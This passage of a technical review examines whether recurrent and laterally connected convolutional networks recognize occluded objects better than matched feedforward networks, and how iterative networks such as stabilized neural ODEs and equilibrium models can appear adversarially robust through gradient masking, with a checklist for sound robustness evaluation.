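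The researchers trained linear decoders to read the target's location, size and orientation from the network's activity. Each property had two possible values, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy rose from 65.2% at the first step to 73.0%, 82.5% and finally 84.9%, while the clutter faded from the image layer. The network had learned to represent these properties although it was trained only to identify the target's category.

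A decoder may find information that the network never uses, so Thorat and colleagues tested whether changing that information affected accuracy. They replaced the recurrent signal entering a layer with the signal from an image in which one property of the target was different. As a control, they changed the signal by the same amount in a random direction. At the third and fourth steps, when most of the clutter faded, giving the image layer a signal for the wrong location reduced accuracy more than the control did. In the convolutional layers, wrong information about size, orientation and category also reduced accuracy more than the control did.

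This is good evidence that the network used the information, but weaker evidence about lateral connections. The clearest result is about feedback, because the signal to the image layer came from higher layers. In the convolutional layers, the researchers replaced lateral and top-down signals together, so this test cannot separate their effects. Removing the lateral connections of the fully connected layer did not reduce accuracy.

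A version of the network that added the signals, as BLT does, represented location, size and orientation about as well but removed much less clutter from the image. Thorat and colleagues' findings about selection may therefore not fully explain how BLT copes with debris.

### Separate excitation and inhibition

A lateral kernel in BL can contain both positive and negative weights, whereas a cortical neuron generally either excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Park, Zhang and Choe (2025), in *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, tested recurrence and the separation of excitation from inhibition in two different models.

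The recurrent model computes its response to the image once, then repeatedly adds it to its previous lateral output and applies the same 7 by 7 lateral kernels. Its architecture is the same as Liang and Hu's. Park and colleagues compared it with a feedforward network that had equally many weights, using gray images of 48 by 48 pixels. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five training runs:

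| | Feedforward | 1 loop | 3 loops | 5 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.6 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50.0 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| Natural Images (photographs) | 79.0 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

More loops also made the activity sparser. Responses to the background weakened and responses to the object strengthened, although nothing in the training directly rewarded this. This effect resembles the suppression of debris, but none of these tests involved occlusion. Park and colleagues also found that features with similar bottom-up kernels developed similar lateral connections. They compare this with the visual cortex of the tree shrew, where lateral fibres tend to link neurons tuned to the same orientation.

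Their second model has one set of lateral kernels for excitation and another for inhibition. An extra term in the training loss pushes the average weight of one set up and that of the other down. One version of this term is

−|tanh(average excitatory weight) − tanh(average inhibitory weight)|

The loss falls as the two averages move apart, but because the tanh function levels off, it drops little more once they are far apart. Individual weights can still have the "wrong" sign.

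With the best of four such terms for each set of images, accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 88.2% to 89.6% on Fashion-MNIST, from 50.8% to 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.6% to 81.5% on Natural Images. These gains are modest, and choosing the best of four terms probably makes them look larger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without the extra term had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training runs, more than the 2.7-point gain.

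This second model applies its lateral kernels only once, to the response to the image, so no activity returns to its own layer. It is therefore feedforward under the definition of recurrence used for the other networks, and its results concern only the separation of signs. Park and colleagues plan to combine the two models.

### From digits to photographs

Recurrence helped less when the targets were objects instead of digits. *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (Ernst, Triesch and Burwick, 2019) compares the same kinds of network trained on handwritten digits and on computer images of 79 household objects, each with two others in front of it. On the digits, BLT had an error of 8.7%, compared with 11.9% for the best feedforward control. On the household objects, BLT had an error of 18.2%, compared with 20.0% for the control, and at 80% occlusion the errors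 were 50.2% and 51.7%.

Giving the networks a second image from the position of the other eye helped much more. With 80% occlusion, B then had an error rate of 18.2% and BLT 15.3%. A second view supplies information that further processing of a single view does not, and the lack of that information seems to have caused much of the difficulty.

The 2021 paper by Ernst and colleagues includes a stricter control, B-D, which has four feedforward layers and as many weights as BL. It also includes a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels. The table gives the percentage of errors with one view:

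| | Linear | B-K | B-D | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, target centred | 50.0 | 30.5 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Handwritten digits, random position | 89.1 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| Clothing, target centred | 40.7 | 29.2 | 21.4 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| Clothing, random position | 89.5 | 51.4 | 40.8 | 36.2 | 35.2 |
| Household objects, target centred | 25.0 | 28.4 | 19.9 | 22.4 | 21.2 |

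B-D made the fewest errors whenever the target was in the centre, and the laterally connected networks made the fewest when it could be anywhere. Ernst and colleagues suggest that B-D learned to rely on the parts of a centred target that usually stay uncovered. The household objects were always centred, so we cannot tell whether B-D's advantage on them came from the objects or from their position. The linear classifier even beat B-K on these objects, which suggests that this test is easier than its realistic images make it look.

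One effect of recurrence did carry over to richer scenes. Kang and colleagues retrained CORnet-R, a recurrent model of the ventral stream, on rendered rooms in which one object partly covered another. The network recognized the partly covered object better when it had to name the front object first than when it had to name the covered one first. The difference shrank as the network ran for more steps but remained significant.

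The evidence from photographs, including the results on CIFAR-10, mostly concerns ordinary recognition. In *Convolutional Neural Networks with Intra-Layer Recurrent Connections for Scene Labeling*, Liang et al. (2015) used lateral layers to label the parts of natural scenes, where context is useful, and outperformed many of the leading models of the time. In 2020, Spoerer and other colleagues extended their approach to large collections of natural photographs. These results make it plausible that lateral connections help with photographs too. However, the large reductions in error under debris come from 32 by 32 images of digits in a single font, and these studies don't show gains of that size for occluded objects in photographs.

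## Recurrence compared with depth, size and computation

Lateral connections reduced errors on cluttered digits, but they also gave the networks more weights and more steps of computation. To find out how much recurrence itself contributes, researchers compare a recurrent network with a feedforward one that has the same number of weights, successive layers after unrolling, or arithmetic operations. Both networks should also learn from the same images. A feedforward network can match all three quantities only if its layers share their weights, which makes it the same as the unrolled recurrent network.

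### Why the controls conflict

Consider a layer that computes 64 features at each of 32 by 32 positions. A 3 by 3 lateral convolution from this layer to itself needs 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. If the network runs for eight steps, it uses these weights seven times, because there is no earlier activity at the first step. Each use takes 36,864 multiplications at 1,024 positions, or about 38 million in total. The table compares the lateral convolution with two feedforward alternatives:

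| Addition to the network | New weights | New units | Successive convolutions | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral connections, eight steps | 36,864 | 0 | 7 | 264 million |
| One more feedforward layer | 36,864 | 65,536 | 1 | 38 million |
| Seven more layers, each with its own weights | 258,048 | 458,752 | 7 | 264 million |

The single-layer control has as many weights as the lateral connections but does a seventh of the arithmetic. The seven-layer control does as much arithmetic as the lateral connections but needs another 36,864 weights for every step. If a recurrent network beats the single-layer control, the reason may be its extra computation, and if it loses to the seven-layer control, the reason may be that control's extra weights.

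### Photographs with equal numbers of weights

Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, applied several of these controls to natural photographs. They trained networks on ImageNet and on ecoset, a collection with 565 categories that is meant to be closer to what people see in everyday life. The recurrent network, BL, has seven convolutional layers with lateral connections and runs for eight steps. As in the digit experiments, B lacks the lateral connections, and the larger feedforward controls have bigger kernels (B-K), more features (B-F) or twice as many layers (B-D). The accuracies are percentages of correct answers:

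| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11.0 | 58.42 | 64.25 |
| B-K | 39.8 | 56.46 | 62.81 |
| B-F | 40.0 | 60.34 | 66.54 |
| B-D | 28.9 | 62.68 | 68.36 |
| BL | 28.9 | 64.37 | 69.98 |

BL beat B-D by about 1.7 percentage points on both sets. The two networks have the same depth and number of weights. B-D has 14 layers, and the longest path from the image to BL's last output also passes through 14 convolutions, seven upward and seven lateral. But BL does roughly seven times as much arithmetic, and its answer is the average of its outputs at all eight steps, which was more accurate than the last output alone.

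The researchers also unrolled BL into a feedforward network, B-U, and let every convolution learn its own weights. B-U does the same arithmetic as BL but has 212.7 million weights, and it was more accurate. Sharing weights across steps therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, but it saves more than 180 million weights.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

A recurrent network can stop before its eighth step on some images. After each step, BL averages its outputs so far, which gives a probability p for every category. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out they are. It is zero if one category has all the probability, 1 bit if two have half each, and about 10 bits if 1,000 categories are equally likely. Spoerer and colleagues set a threshold, and the network stopped at the first step where the entropy fell below it.

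With a low threshold, BL takes longer and is more accurate. The researchers chose thresholds at which BL used about as much arithmetic per image, on average, as each feedforward control. The accuracies then differed by less than 0.4 points in every case but one. The exception was ImageNet accuracy after a single pass, where B reached 58.42% and BL 57.71%. (They left out B-K, which did worse than B.)

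BL's advantage over B-D therefore came from doing more computation with the same weights. When BL ran for the same number of steps on every image, it was somewhat less accurate than B-D for a similar amount of computation. It matched B-D's accuracy only by stopping early on easy images and using the saved computation for hard ones. A feedforward network with outputs at several layers could also stop early, but the controls in this comparison always ran every layer.

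### Predicting human reaction times

If BL's extra steps resemble what people do with extra time, it should need more steps for images that people take longer to recognize. Spoerer and colleagues asked 20 people to judge as quickly as possible whether each of 96 isolated objects on a gray background was animate. They gave each network eight readouts for the same judgment and counted how many it went through before the readout's entropy fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold using other people and other images, to avoid fitting it to the data they were trying to predict.

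BL trained on ecoset predicted individual reaction times better than every feedforward network in the comparison, including B-U. BL trained on ImageNet also beat B-U, but was not significantly better than the deep feedforward network Xception or B-D trained on ecoset. B-D predicted reaction times better after training on ecoset than on ImageNet, so the match depends partly on the training images. None of the networks predicted a person's reaction times as well as the average of the other participants did.

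The comparison with B-U is the most informative, because B-U does the same sequence of operations as BL. But the readouts differed. BL's had a memory, and its output at step t was

y(t) = σ(α y(t−1) + w · p(t) + b)

Here p(t) is a compressed version of the network's activity, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and α, w and b are learned. The feedforward networks had eight separate readouts without the term α y(t−1), so they could not accumulate evidence in this way. No feedforward network predicted reaction times significantly better than a BL network whose own weights were random. This suggests that some of BL's success came from its readout or general design rather than from what it had learned about objects.

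The images were also easy, with the median participant making no errors on 91 of the 96. The result is evidence that recurrent networks can model decision times, but it doesn't show whether they recognize occluded or cluttered objects the way people do.

### Some recurrent circuits add nothing

*Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* reports that adding standard recurrent circuits to a six-layer feedforward network slightly raised its accuracy on ImageNet photographs. One of these circuits was the LSTM, which has learned gates that control what it stores. Adding feedforward layers or features instead raised accuracy more and required fewer weights.

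To avoid the conflict between weights and depth, the researchers also trained a second copy of each recurrent network that ran only long enough to use every connection once. The copy has the same weights, so any difference must come from the additional steps. With the standard circuits there was hardly any difference.

Spoerer and colleagues suggest that these recurrent networks did badly because they were small. The plain recurrent version had only 39% as many weights as the deeper feedforward control and 45% as many as the wider one. The difference in size might explain why the controls did better, but it can't explain why copies of the recurrent networks that ran for less time did about as well.

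Recurrent circuits did better when they combined gates with a path that lets the image's signal through unchanged at the first step. An automated search over thousands of such circuits with different feedback connections produced networks that nearly matched ResNet-34, a feedforward network with almost twice as many layers. A typical network from the search reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet with 15.5 million weights, while ResNet-34 reached 73.1% with 21.8 million.

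More than 80% of the circuits at the start of the search failed to learn or became unstable in training. One randomly chosen early network beat its feedforward starting point when it ran briefly, but not when it ran for its full number of steps. The details of the circuit therefore matter at least as much as whether it is recurrent, and extra steps can hurt performance.

### Counting units instead of weights

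A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so it can have few weights but many units. Brains can't share connections across positions, and every additional neuron takes up space and energy. Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues therefore measured network size by the number of units in *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (2021), the preprint of their 2022 paper on solution times in monkey IT. Recurrent networks with high ImageNet accuracy and few units best matched those solution times and the late responses in V4 and IT. The pattern was less clear when they counted weights instead.

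In their final paper, Nayebi and colleagues describe recurrence as mediating a trade-off between task performance and network size. Like van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's argument, this claim concerns efficiency, and it leaves open whether a feedforward network with unlimited units could recognize the same images.

The match with neural responses is also weaker support for recurrence than it sounds. In the 2018 work, the recurrent network predicted V4 and IT responses significantly better than the feedforward network only after the feedforward network had stopped responding. A feedforward unit stops responding a fixed delay after the image disappears, so any model whose activity lasts longer has an advantage from then on. However, a model whose activity simply decayed did not predict the responses as well as the recurrent network.

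Kubilius and colleagues also designed CORnet-S to be economical. It has four areas, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. The last three feed their output back through themselves, for a total of two passes in V2 and IT and four in V4. With 15 layers, the network reached 73.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the highest of any network with fewer than 50 layers in their comparison.

Their measure of depth counts each layer once. The repeated areas in CORnet-S make five extra passes of three or four convolutions each, so an image goes through 30 to 35 layers. ResNet-34 had the same accuracy as CORnet-S in the 2018 study. Training differed between the two studies, but the figures are what we would expect if repeating layers improves accuracy about as much as adding separate ones. On each repeat, an area in CORnet-S processes only its own previous output, so the network resembles a deep feedforward network with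 shared weights more than BL does.

CORnet-S also had the highest Brain-Score (0.471), the average of four neural and behavioral measures. The researchers used this score to select the network's final version. About 0.06 of the score came from the match with solution times, a measure on which feedforward networks could not score. Without that measure, CORnet-S was still among the best.

When the researchers varied the design, having at least a few repeats mattered most for the other three measures, but adding more did not help. Removing repeats also removes successive operations, so this test can't separate the effects of recurrence from those of depth.

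### People and networks on degraded photographs

None of these comparisons set out to test degraded images. Maniquet and colleagues did so in 2025, with a range of damage much wider than in most earlier studies. They cut out 80 objects from photographs, ten from each of eight categories (person, cat, bird, tree, fire hydrant, building, bus and banana). Then they made 16 degraded versions of each:

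- In two versions, they put light or heavy clutter behind the object.
- In four, they covered 40% or 80% of it with black blobs, either a few large ones or many small ones.
- In four more, they deleted the same shares of the object in the same ways.
- In another four, a black surface covered the object, with large or small openings that left 60% or 20% of it visible.
- In the last two, they scrambled either the fine or the coarse detail.

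Participants saw each image for 50 ms, followed by a blank screen or a mask, and chose one of the eight categories. The analysis included 218 of the 231 participants. The study measured only their choices and reaction times, not brain activity.

The mask lowered accuracy in the eight most difficult conditions, but not significantly in the nine easiest, which included the undamaged objects. Reaction times were longer in conditions where the mask lowered accuracy more (r = 0.92). The researchers take both results as signs of recurrent processing, but difficulty alone could also explain them, as with Tang and colleagues' fragments.

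The study compared people with nine recurrent and six feedforward networks. The recurrent networks had lateral connections, feedback connections or both, and included CORnet-S and relatives of the BLT network. For the CORnet and BLT families, the researchers also built a deeper feedforward network with about as many weights as one of the larger recurrent ones. All the networks trained on ImageNet and then on 32,000 undamaged pictures of the eight categories. None trained on the degraded versions, so they all had to generalize to unfamiliar damage.

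Recurrent networks were generally more accurate than the small feedforward networks they extended, but about as accurate as feedforward networks of similar size. VGG16, a feedforward network with 110 million weights, was the most accurate, beating the others by about ten percentage points on average. Across the 15 networks, accuracy correlated with the number of weights, more strongly in the difficult conditions (r = 0.75) than in the easy ones (r = 0.55). After controlling for size, recurrence made no significant difference to accuracy.

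That last result doesn't rule out a small benefit, because fifteen networks are too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one estimated for architecture. That estimate was 1.3 percentage points, close to BL's advantage over B-D on ImageNet. The deeper controls had both more layers and more weights than the small networks, so the measure of size may partly reflect depth.

### Did the recurrent networks err like people?

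Maniquet and colleagues tested whether the same images were difficult for networks and people by correlating each network's accuracy in the 17 conditions with human accuracy. The correlation can be high even when a network is less accurate than people. It was highest for VGG16 (0.85). The deeper feedforward controls reached 0.77 and 0.80, each higher than any other network in its family. Removing the mask should have favoured the recurrent networks, since people could then use all of their recurrent processing, but larger networks matched people better with or without the mask.

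The researchers also compared which wrong categories people and networks chose. Among the recurrent networks, larger ones made errors less like people's (r = −0.84), while the feedforward networks showed no significant trend. On trials with a mask, the correlation with human errors was 0.15 for recurrent networks and 0.30 for feedforward ones. Without a mask, the figures were 0.30 and 0.36. This smaller gap is what we would expect if people's errors reflect more recurrent processing when there is no mask. But the researchers treat the two results as the same trend, and human errors were not very consistent. The correlation between halves of the human data was 0.43 with a mask and 0.36 without.

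No type of recurrent connection was especially helpful against a particular type of damage. Lateral connections in the first layer, for example, gave no special benefit against clutter. People did much better than the networks when many small blobs hid 80% of the object, so even the networks with these forms of recurrence lacked something that people use to recognize heavily covered objects.

The study read each recurrent network's answer at only one time step, so it may have missed similarities in how people and networks reach an answer. Training also never required the networks to handle occlusion, so their recurrent connections were not optimized for it. Maniquet and colleagues suggest that training on occluded images could reveal differences between architectures.

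### Brain dynamics and the layers of a feedforward network

Maniquet and colleagues acknowledge earlier reports that recurrent networks match brain activity better than feedforward ones. Kietzmann and colleagues' 2019 work on human brain dynamics is part of this research. Two more recent studies suggest that recurrence in the brain serves some of the same functions as additional layers in a network.

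Xie and colleagues compared human brain activity with convolutional networks, using masks to isolate the effects of recurrence. They found these effects from about 100 ms in early visual cortex, and at around 175 and 300 ms in lateral occipital cortex, a higher visual area that responds to objects. There, recurrence shifted the activity from representing mostly mid-level features to representing higher-level ones. Passing through more layers of a feedforward network has a similar effect.

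In monkeys, Anthes and colleagues found that IT activity predicted from V4 resembled early layers of a feedforward network at first and late layers afterwards. They adapted an analysis by Kietzmann and colleagues to test whether each prediction explained some IT activity that the other did not. The early prediction did so between 56 and 96 ms, and the late one between 106 and 152 ms.

The best linear mapping from V4 to IT also differed between the two periods. This looks more like B-U, where each step has its own weights, than like BL, which reuses them. But the weights of a fitted mapping can change because V4 is representing something different, even if the synaptic connections between the areas stay the same.

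### How much of the advantage belongs to recurrence

On degraded images, most of the advantage of recurrent networks seems to come from performing more steps of computation in sequence, which adding feedforward layers can also do. The large gains with digit debris in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* were over controls with only two layers. In tests by Ernst and colleagues, a deeper feedforward control did better than BL on centred targets, and in tests by Kang and colleagues, another nearly matched the best recurrent network. Deeper feedforward networks also fit the late IT responses that Kar and colleagues recorded better than shallower ones did, which supports this explanation.

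The main exception is digits and clothing at random positions, where Ernst and colleagues' BL made clearly fewer errors than the deeper control. BL applies the same lateral weights everywhere in the image, which may be an efficient way to learn to handle occluders at any position. But BL also did more arithmetic than the control, so this result does not isolate the effect of weight sharing.

Training also has a large influence, although these studies don't measure how much. Recurrent networks had their clearest advantage after training on occluded targets, and no reliable advantage over feedforward networks of similar size after training on undamaged photographs. But the studies with occluded targets used simple digits and small networks, so the difference may not be due to training alone. A more direct test would train BL, B-D and B-U on the same partly hidden photographs and then test them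 with unfamiliar occluders. If B-U matched BL using separate weights at every step, recurrence would still reduce the number of weights and units needed, but it would not be necessary for recognition.

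## When iteration only hides the gradient: the stabilized neural ODE

Extra steps of computation can help a network recognize a partly hidden object. They can also make the network look more robust to attacks than it is, if backpropagating through them makes the gradient useless. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, found this kind of gradient masking in a network they had designed.

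### A network that follows a differential equation

In a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), an equation gives the rate at which a layer's activity changes, and a numerical solver computes the final activity step by step. Each step applies the same weights to the layer's earlier activity, so the network is recurrent.

Huang and colleagues chose an equation that should keep disturbances from growing. Each block of their network has two groups of units, x and z:

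dz/dt = σ(W x − γz)

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀ z − γx)

Here x starts as the input to the block, and the final value of z is the block's output. The function σ always rises with its input, and γ is a small damping factor. The same weights act in both directions between x and z, with opposite signs. Without σ and γ, the equations would only rotate the combined activity of x and z, so the distance between two images would stay the same.

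The paper offers a proof that the full equations are Lyapunov stable when γ is positive. This means that the output stays within any chosen distance of its original value, however long the equations run, if the change to the input is small enough. But the theorem gives no bound on how small the change must be, and an attacker's perturbation may be larger. The experiments also set γ to zero, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

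### Strong against PGD, weak against other attacks

The researchers trained two such networks on CIFAR-10. SONet uses the stabilized block throughout, while SOBlock uses it only as the first layer of ResNet10, a feedforward network. Neither had adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbations computed against it. For comparison, they trained an ordinary ResNet10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes the network when a perturbation changes its output.

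The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the wider versions of these networks, with an L-infinity limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). CW, the Carlini-Wagner attack, uses the gradient of a different loss from PGD's. SPSA estimates the slope from the network's outputs for randomly altered images, without using the network's gradients.

| | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
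|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet10 with TRADES | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Both stabilized networks seemed more robust than the adversarially trained one under 20 steps of PGD, and their clean accuracy was much higher. But SOBlock misclassified every image under CW. SPSA uses less information than PGD, so it should do less damage. It did less damage to the TRADES network but far more to the stabilized networks.

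### Tracing the score to the solver

Huang and colleagues then varied the solver, using SOBlock with a larger base network. They also tested ODENet, a neural ODE without the stabilized equation. The Euler and RK4 solvers take steps of fixed length, while Dopri5 estimates its error at each step and shortens the step if the error exceeds a set tolerance.

| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
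|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | RK4 | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
| ODENet | Euler | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| ODENet | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |

The stabilized equation gave no protection with fixed solver steps, and even the ordinary equation looked fairly robust with adaptive steps. The researchers attribute this apparent robustness to the adaptive solver, whose step lengths change with the image and so disturb the gradients that PGD needs.

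Each network trained with its own solver, so the networks also had different weights. From this table alone, we can't rule out that adaptive solvers produce truly more robust weights, but the CW and SPSA results make that unlikely. The high PGD scores were clearly misleading, but the exact mechanism is less certain, so the "might" in the paper's title seems right. A looser tolerance should disturb the gradient more, yet with Bosh3, another adaptive solver, accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD was highest at the middle of three tolerances.

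### How other recurrent classifiers can mask gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The causes of masking they identify include operations with no useful gradient, randomness, and repeated computation that amounts to a very deep network when unrolled, all of which can occur in a recurrent classifier.

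A thresholded unit has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a slight change to its input usually leaves its output the same. In Tang and colleagues' attractor model, whose units start at one of two values, an attacker would not be able to use the gradient to find which units to flip.

Saturated units, whose output has levelled off, cause a similar problem. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) proposed pushing units into saturation as a defense. Brendel and Bethge (2017) showed in a comment on that paper that the attacks had failed only because of limited numerical precision, and that they succeeded with a more stable estimate of the gradient.

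Gradients can also vanish or explode over many steps. Both can happen in a single unit that updates by h(t) = tanh(3h(t−1)), where tanh levels off at −1 and 1. If the unit starts at 0.1, it settles near 0.995. After ten steps, the gradient of its activity with respect to the starting value is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and after a few dozen more, a computer at ordinary precision rounds it to zero. Yet lowering the start by 0.2 makes the unit settle near −0.995. The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes, but it doesn't help an attacker find this larger one. If the unit starts at exactly zero, the gradient after ten steps is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and a slope that steep is accurate only for minute changes to the start.

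Adaptive stopping can make a network's output jump. For example, a slight change to an image might make Spoerer and colleagues' BL network stop a step earlier or later. A gradient computed for a fixed number of steps does not account for that change in stopping time.

Random noise inside a network changes the gradient from run to run, so an attack based on one run may fail on the next. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defense that combines noisy versions of an image at several resolutions. Attacks that took the randomness and averaging into account cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of their report had overstated the drop because a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than allowed.

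Masking does not require any of these features. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a fully differentiable network, so a gradient that can be computed through every step is not necessarily useful.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes these in a longer checklist, which papers such as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still follow.

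- A one-step attack beats a many-step one. The many-step attack has more chances to find an error, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- A gradient-free or transfer attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows everything the others know and more, so its gradients must be misleading it.
- Accuracy does not approach zero as the allowed perturbation grows. An L-infinity limit of half the pixel range is enough to turn every image the same gray, which makes accuracy better than guessing impossible. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network kept 16% accuracy when an iterative attack could change pixels by any amount, and the researchers concluded that its gradients were masked.
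- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses. A search guided by useful gradients should do better than blind guessing.
- Doubling the number of attack steps still lowers accuracy. The attack has not finished, so the score is too high. SONet's fall from 61.62% to 24.25% between 20 and 1,000 steps is an example.
- Two reasonable one-step attacks give very different results. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds this sign, on the grounds that the gradient then gives a poor direction.

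A network can pass all these checks and still fail against a better attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Networks that settle to an equilibrium

A deep equilibrium network applies one layer f repeatedly until its activity z stops changing, so that z = f(z, x) for an image x. In practice, a solver searches for this state directly. Because nearby activity converges to this state, researchers expected small perturbations to have little effect.

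Yang, Pang and Liu found no such protection in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023). After ordinary training, their network correctly classified 92.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images but none after a ten-step PGD attack. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) also concludes from earlier work that equilibrium networks are not robust on their own, and notes that several earlier tests used inexact gradients.

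Adversarial training made the networks more robust, but also harder to test. The usual gradient formula assumes that a network has reached equilibrium, but one network ran for only eight solver steps and had not. When PGD used that formula, the network's accuracy rose slightly, from 78.24% on clean images to 79.97%. When Yang and colleagues computed the gradient by unrolling instead, accuracy fell to 37.07%. Square, the gradient-free random search in AutoAttack, reduced it to 5.95%.

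An attack's success also depends on which solver state it takes the gradient from. Yang and colleagues took another network's output before its solver had finished. This early output was correct for 75.25% of images when the attack used the gradient at the final state, but for only 12.44% when it used a gradient from an intermediate state.

When attacks used better gradients and each network used its best defense, adversarially trained equilibrium networks did about as well as feedforward networks with as many weights. Yang and colleagues call them competitive or even slightly better. But if we take each network's worse result under PGD and AutoAttack, the equilibrium networks scored slightly lower. The smaller one reached 47.12% against 48.51% for ResNet-18, and the larger one 51.70% against 52.19% for a wide ResNet. These results show no sign that settling to an equilibrium adds robustness.

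Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, reached a similar conclusion about SODEF, which adds a neural ODE with stable equilibrium points to a network trained with TRADES. Its designers had reported 57.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, including attacks transferred from the TRADES network. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no error, so most of the transferred images were not perturbed. Croce and colleagues instead transferred perturbations that raised the loss as much as possible, whether or not they had fooled the TRADES network. SODEF's accuracy then fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the TRADES network alone. They also tested eight other defenses that iterate at test time, and the reported robustness of all eight was too high.

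### What a convincing test reports

These cases and guides suggest what a study should report before it credits recurrence with robustness:

- Gradients through every step. The attack should cover all the steps the network uses for its answer, average over any randomness, and use smooth approximations of thresholds when it computes the gradient. If a solver or stopping rule makes the gradient unreliable, the study should also try gradients from intermediate states.
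- More than one attack family. A long PGD attack from several starting points, a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack fail for different reasons. As in AutoAttack, an image should count as correct only if the network withstands all of them.
- A matched feedforward baseline. It should have the same training and a similar size, and face equally strong attacks. Without it, we can't tell whether recurrence contributed anything, as SODEF shows.
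- An adversarially trained baseline. This shows what a known method achieves against the same perturbations. It also helps to check the attacks, since SPSA's results on the TRADES network were what we would expect without masking.

The study should also report clean accuracy and a curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Even then, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under attack. Guaranteeing a minimum requires a proof, and Yang and colleagues note that such proofs exist for a restricted class of equilibrium networks but are hard to extend to large networks.

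Recent work meets these standards unevenly. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) compares stabilized networks under FGSM and a close relative. Both are one-step attacks, so they cannot rule out gradient masking. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) tests classifiers that read the weights of a small network representing the image, rather than the image itself. These classifiers resisted most white-box attacks, but the paper identifies obfuscated gradients as the likely cause.

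*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) has a stronger design. It tests a stabilized neural ODE with transfer attacks, Square and AutoAttack at a limit of 16/255, and compares it with adversarially trained networks. Combining the stabilized network with TRADES gave the best result under almost every attack. This suggests that stability may add something to adversarial training, but not that stability can replace adversarial training.

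*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) makes the bolder claim that robustness can emerge from "oscillatory predictive learning" without adversarial training, and presents AutoAttack as the standard test. Croce and colleagues caution that attacks designed for static networks, including AutoAttack, may fail against networks that iterate at test time. A high AutoAttack score would therefore only weakly support this claim unless attacks adapted to the network's dynamics gave a similar result.

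## Lateral connections and lateral competition under attack

Neural ODEs and equilibrium networks have little in common with the visual cortex beyond recurrence. Other researchers have given convolutional networks lateral connections modelled on those of the cortex or the retina. Several have suggested that these connections protect against attacks, but few of them ran an attack strong enough to test this.

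### Lateral connections tested with noise

In the brain, recurrent connections "may provide some level of immunity" to adversarial attacks, write Hu and Mihalas (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields*. Their network, CNNEx, starts as an ordinary network with two convolutional layers. After training it, they froze its weights and calculated lateral weights from how often pairs of units respond to the same images:

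W = ⟨ab⟩ / (⟨a⟩⟨b⟩) − 1

Here a and b are the responses of two units in the same layer, and the angle brackets denote an average over the training images. Suppose that each unit's response is 1 for 20% of the images and 0 for the rest. If both units respond to 10% of all the images, the weight is 0.10/0.04 − 1 = 1.5. If they respond independently, it is 0, and if they never respond together, it is −1. Each unit then multiplies its response by 1 + cS, where c is a small constant and S is the weighted sum of its neighbours' responses.

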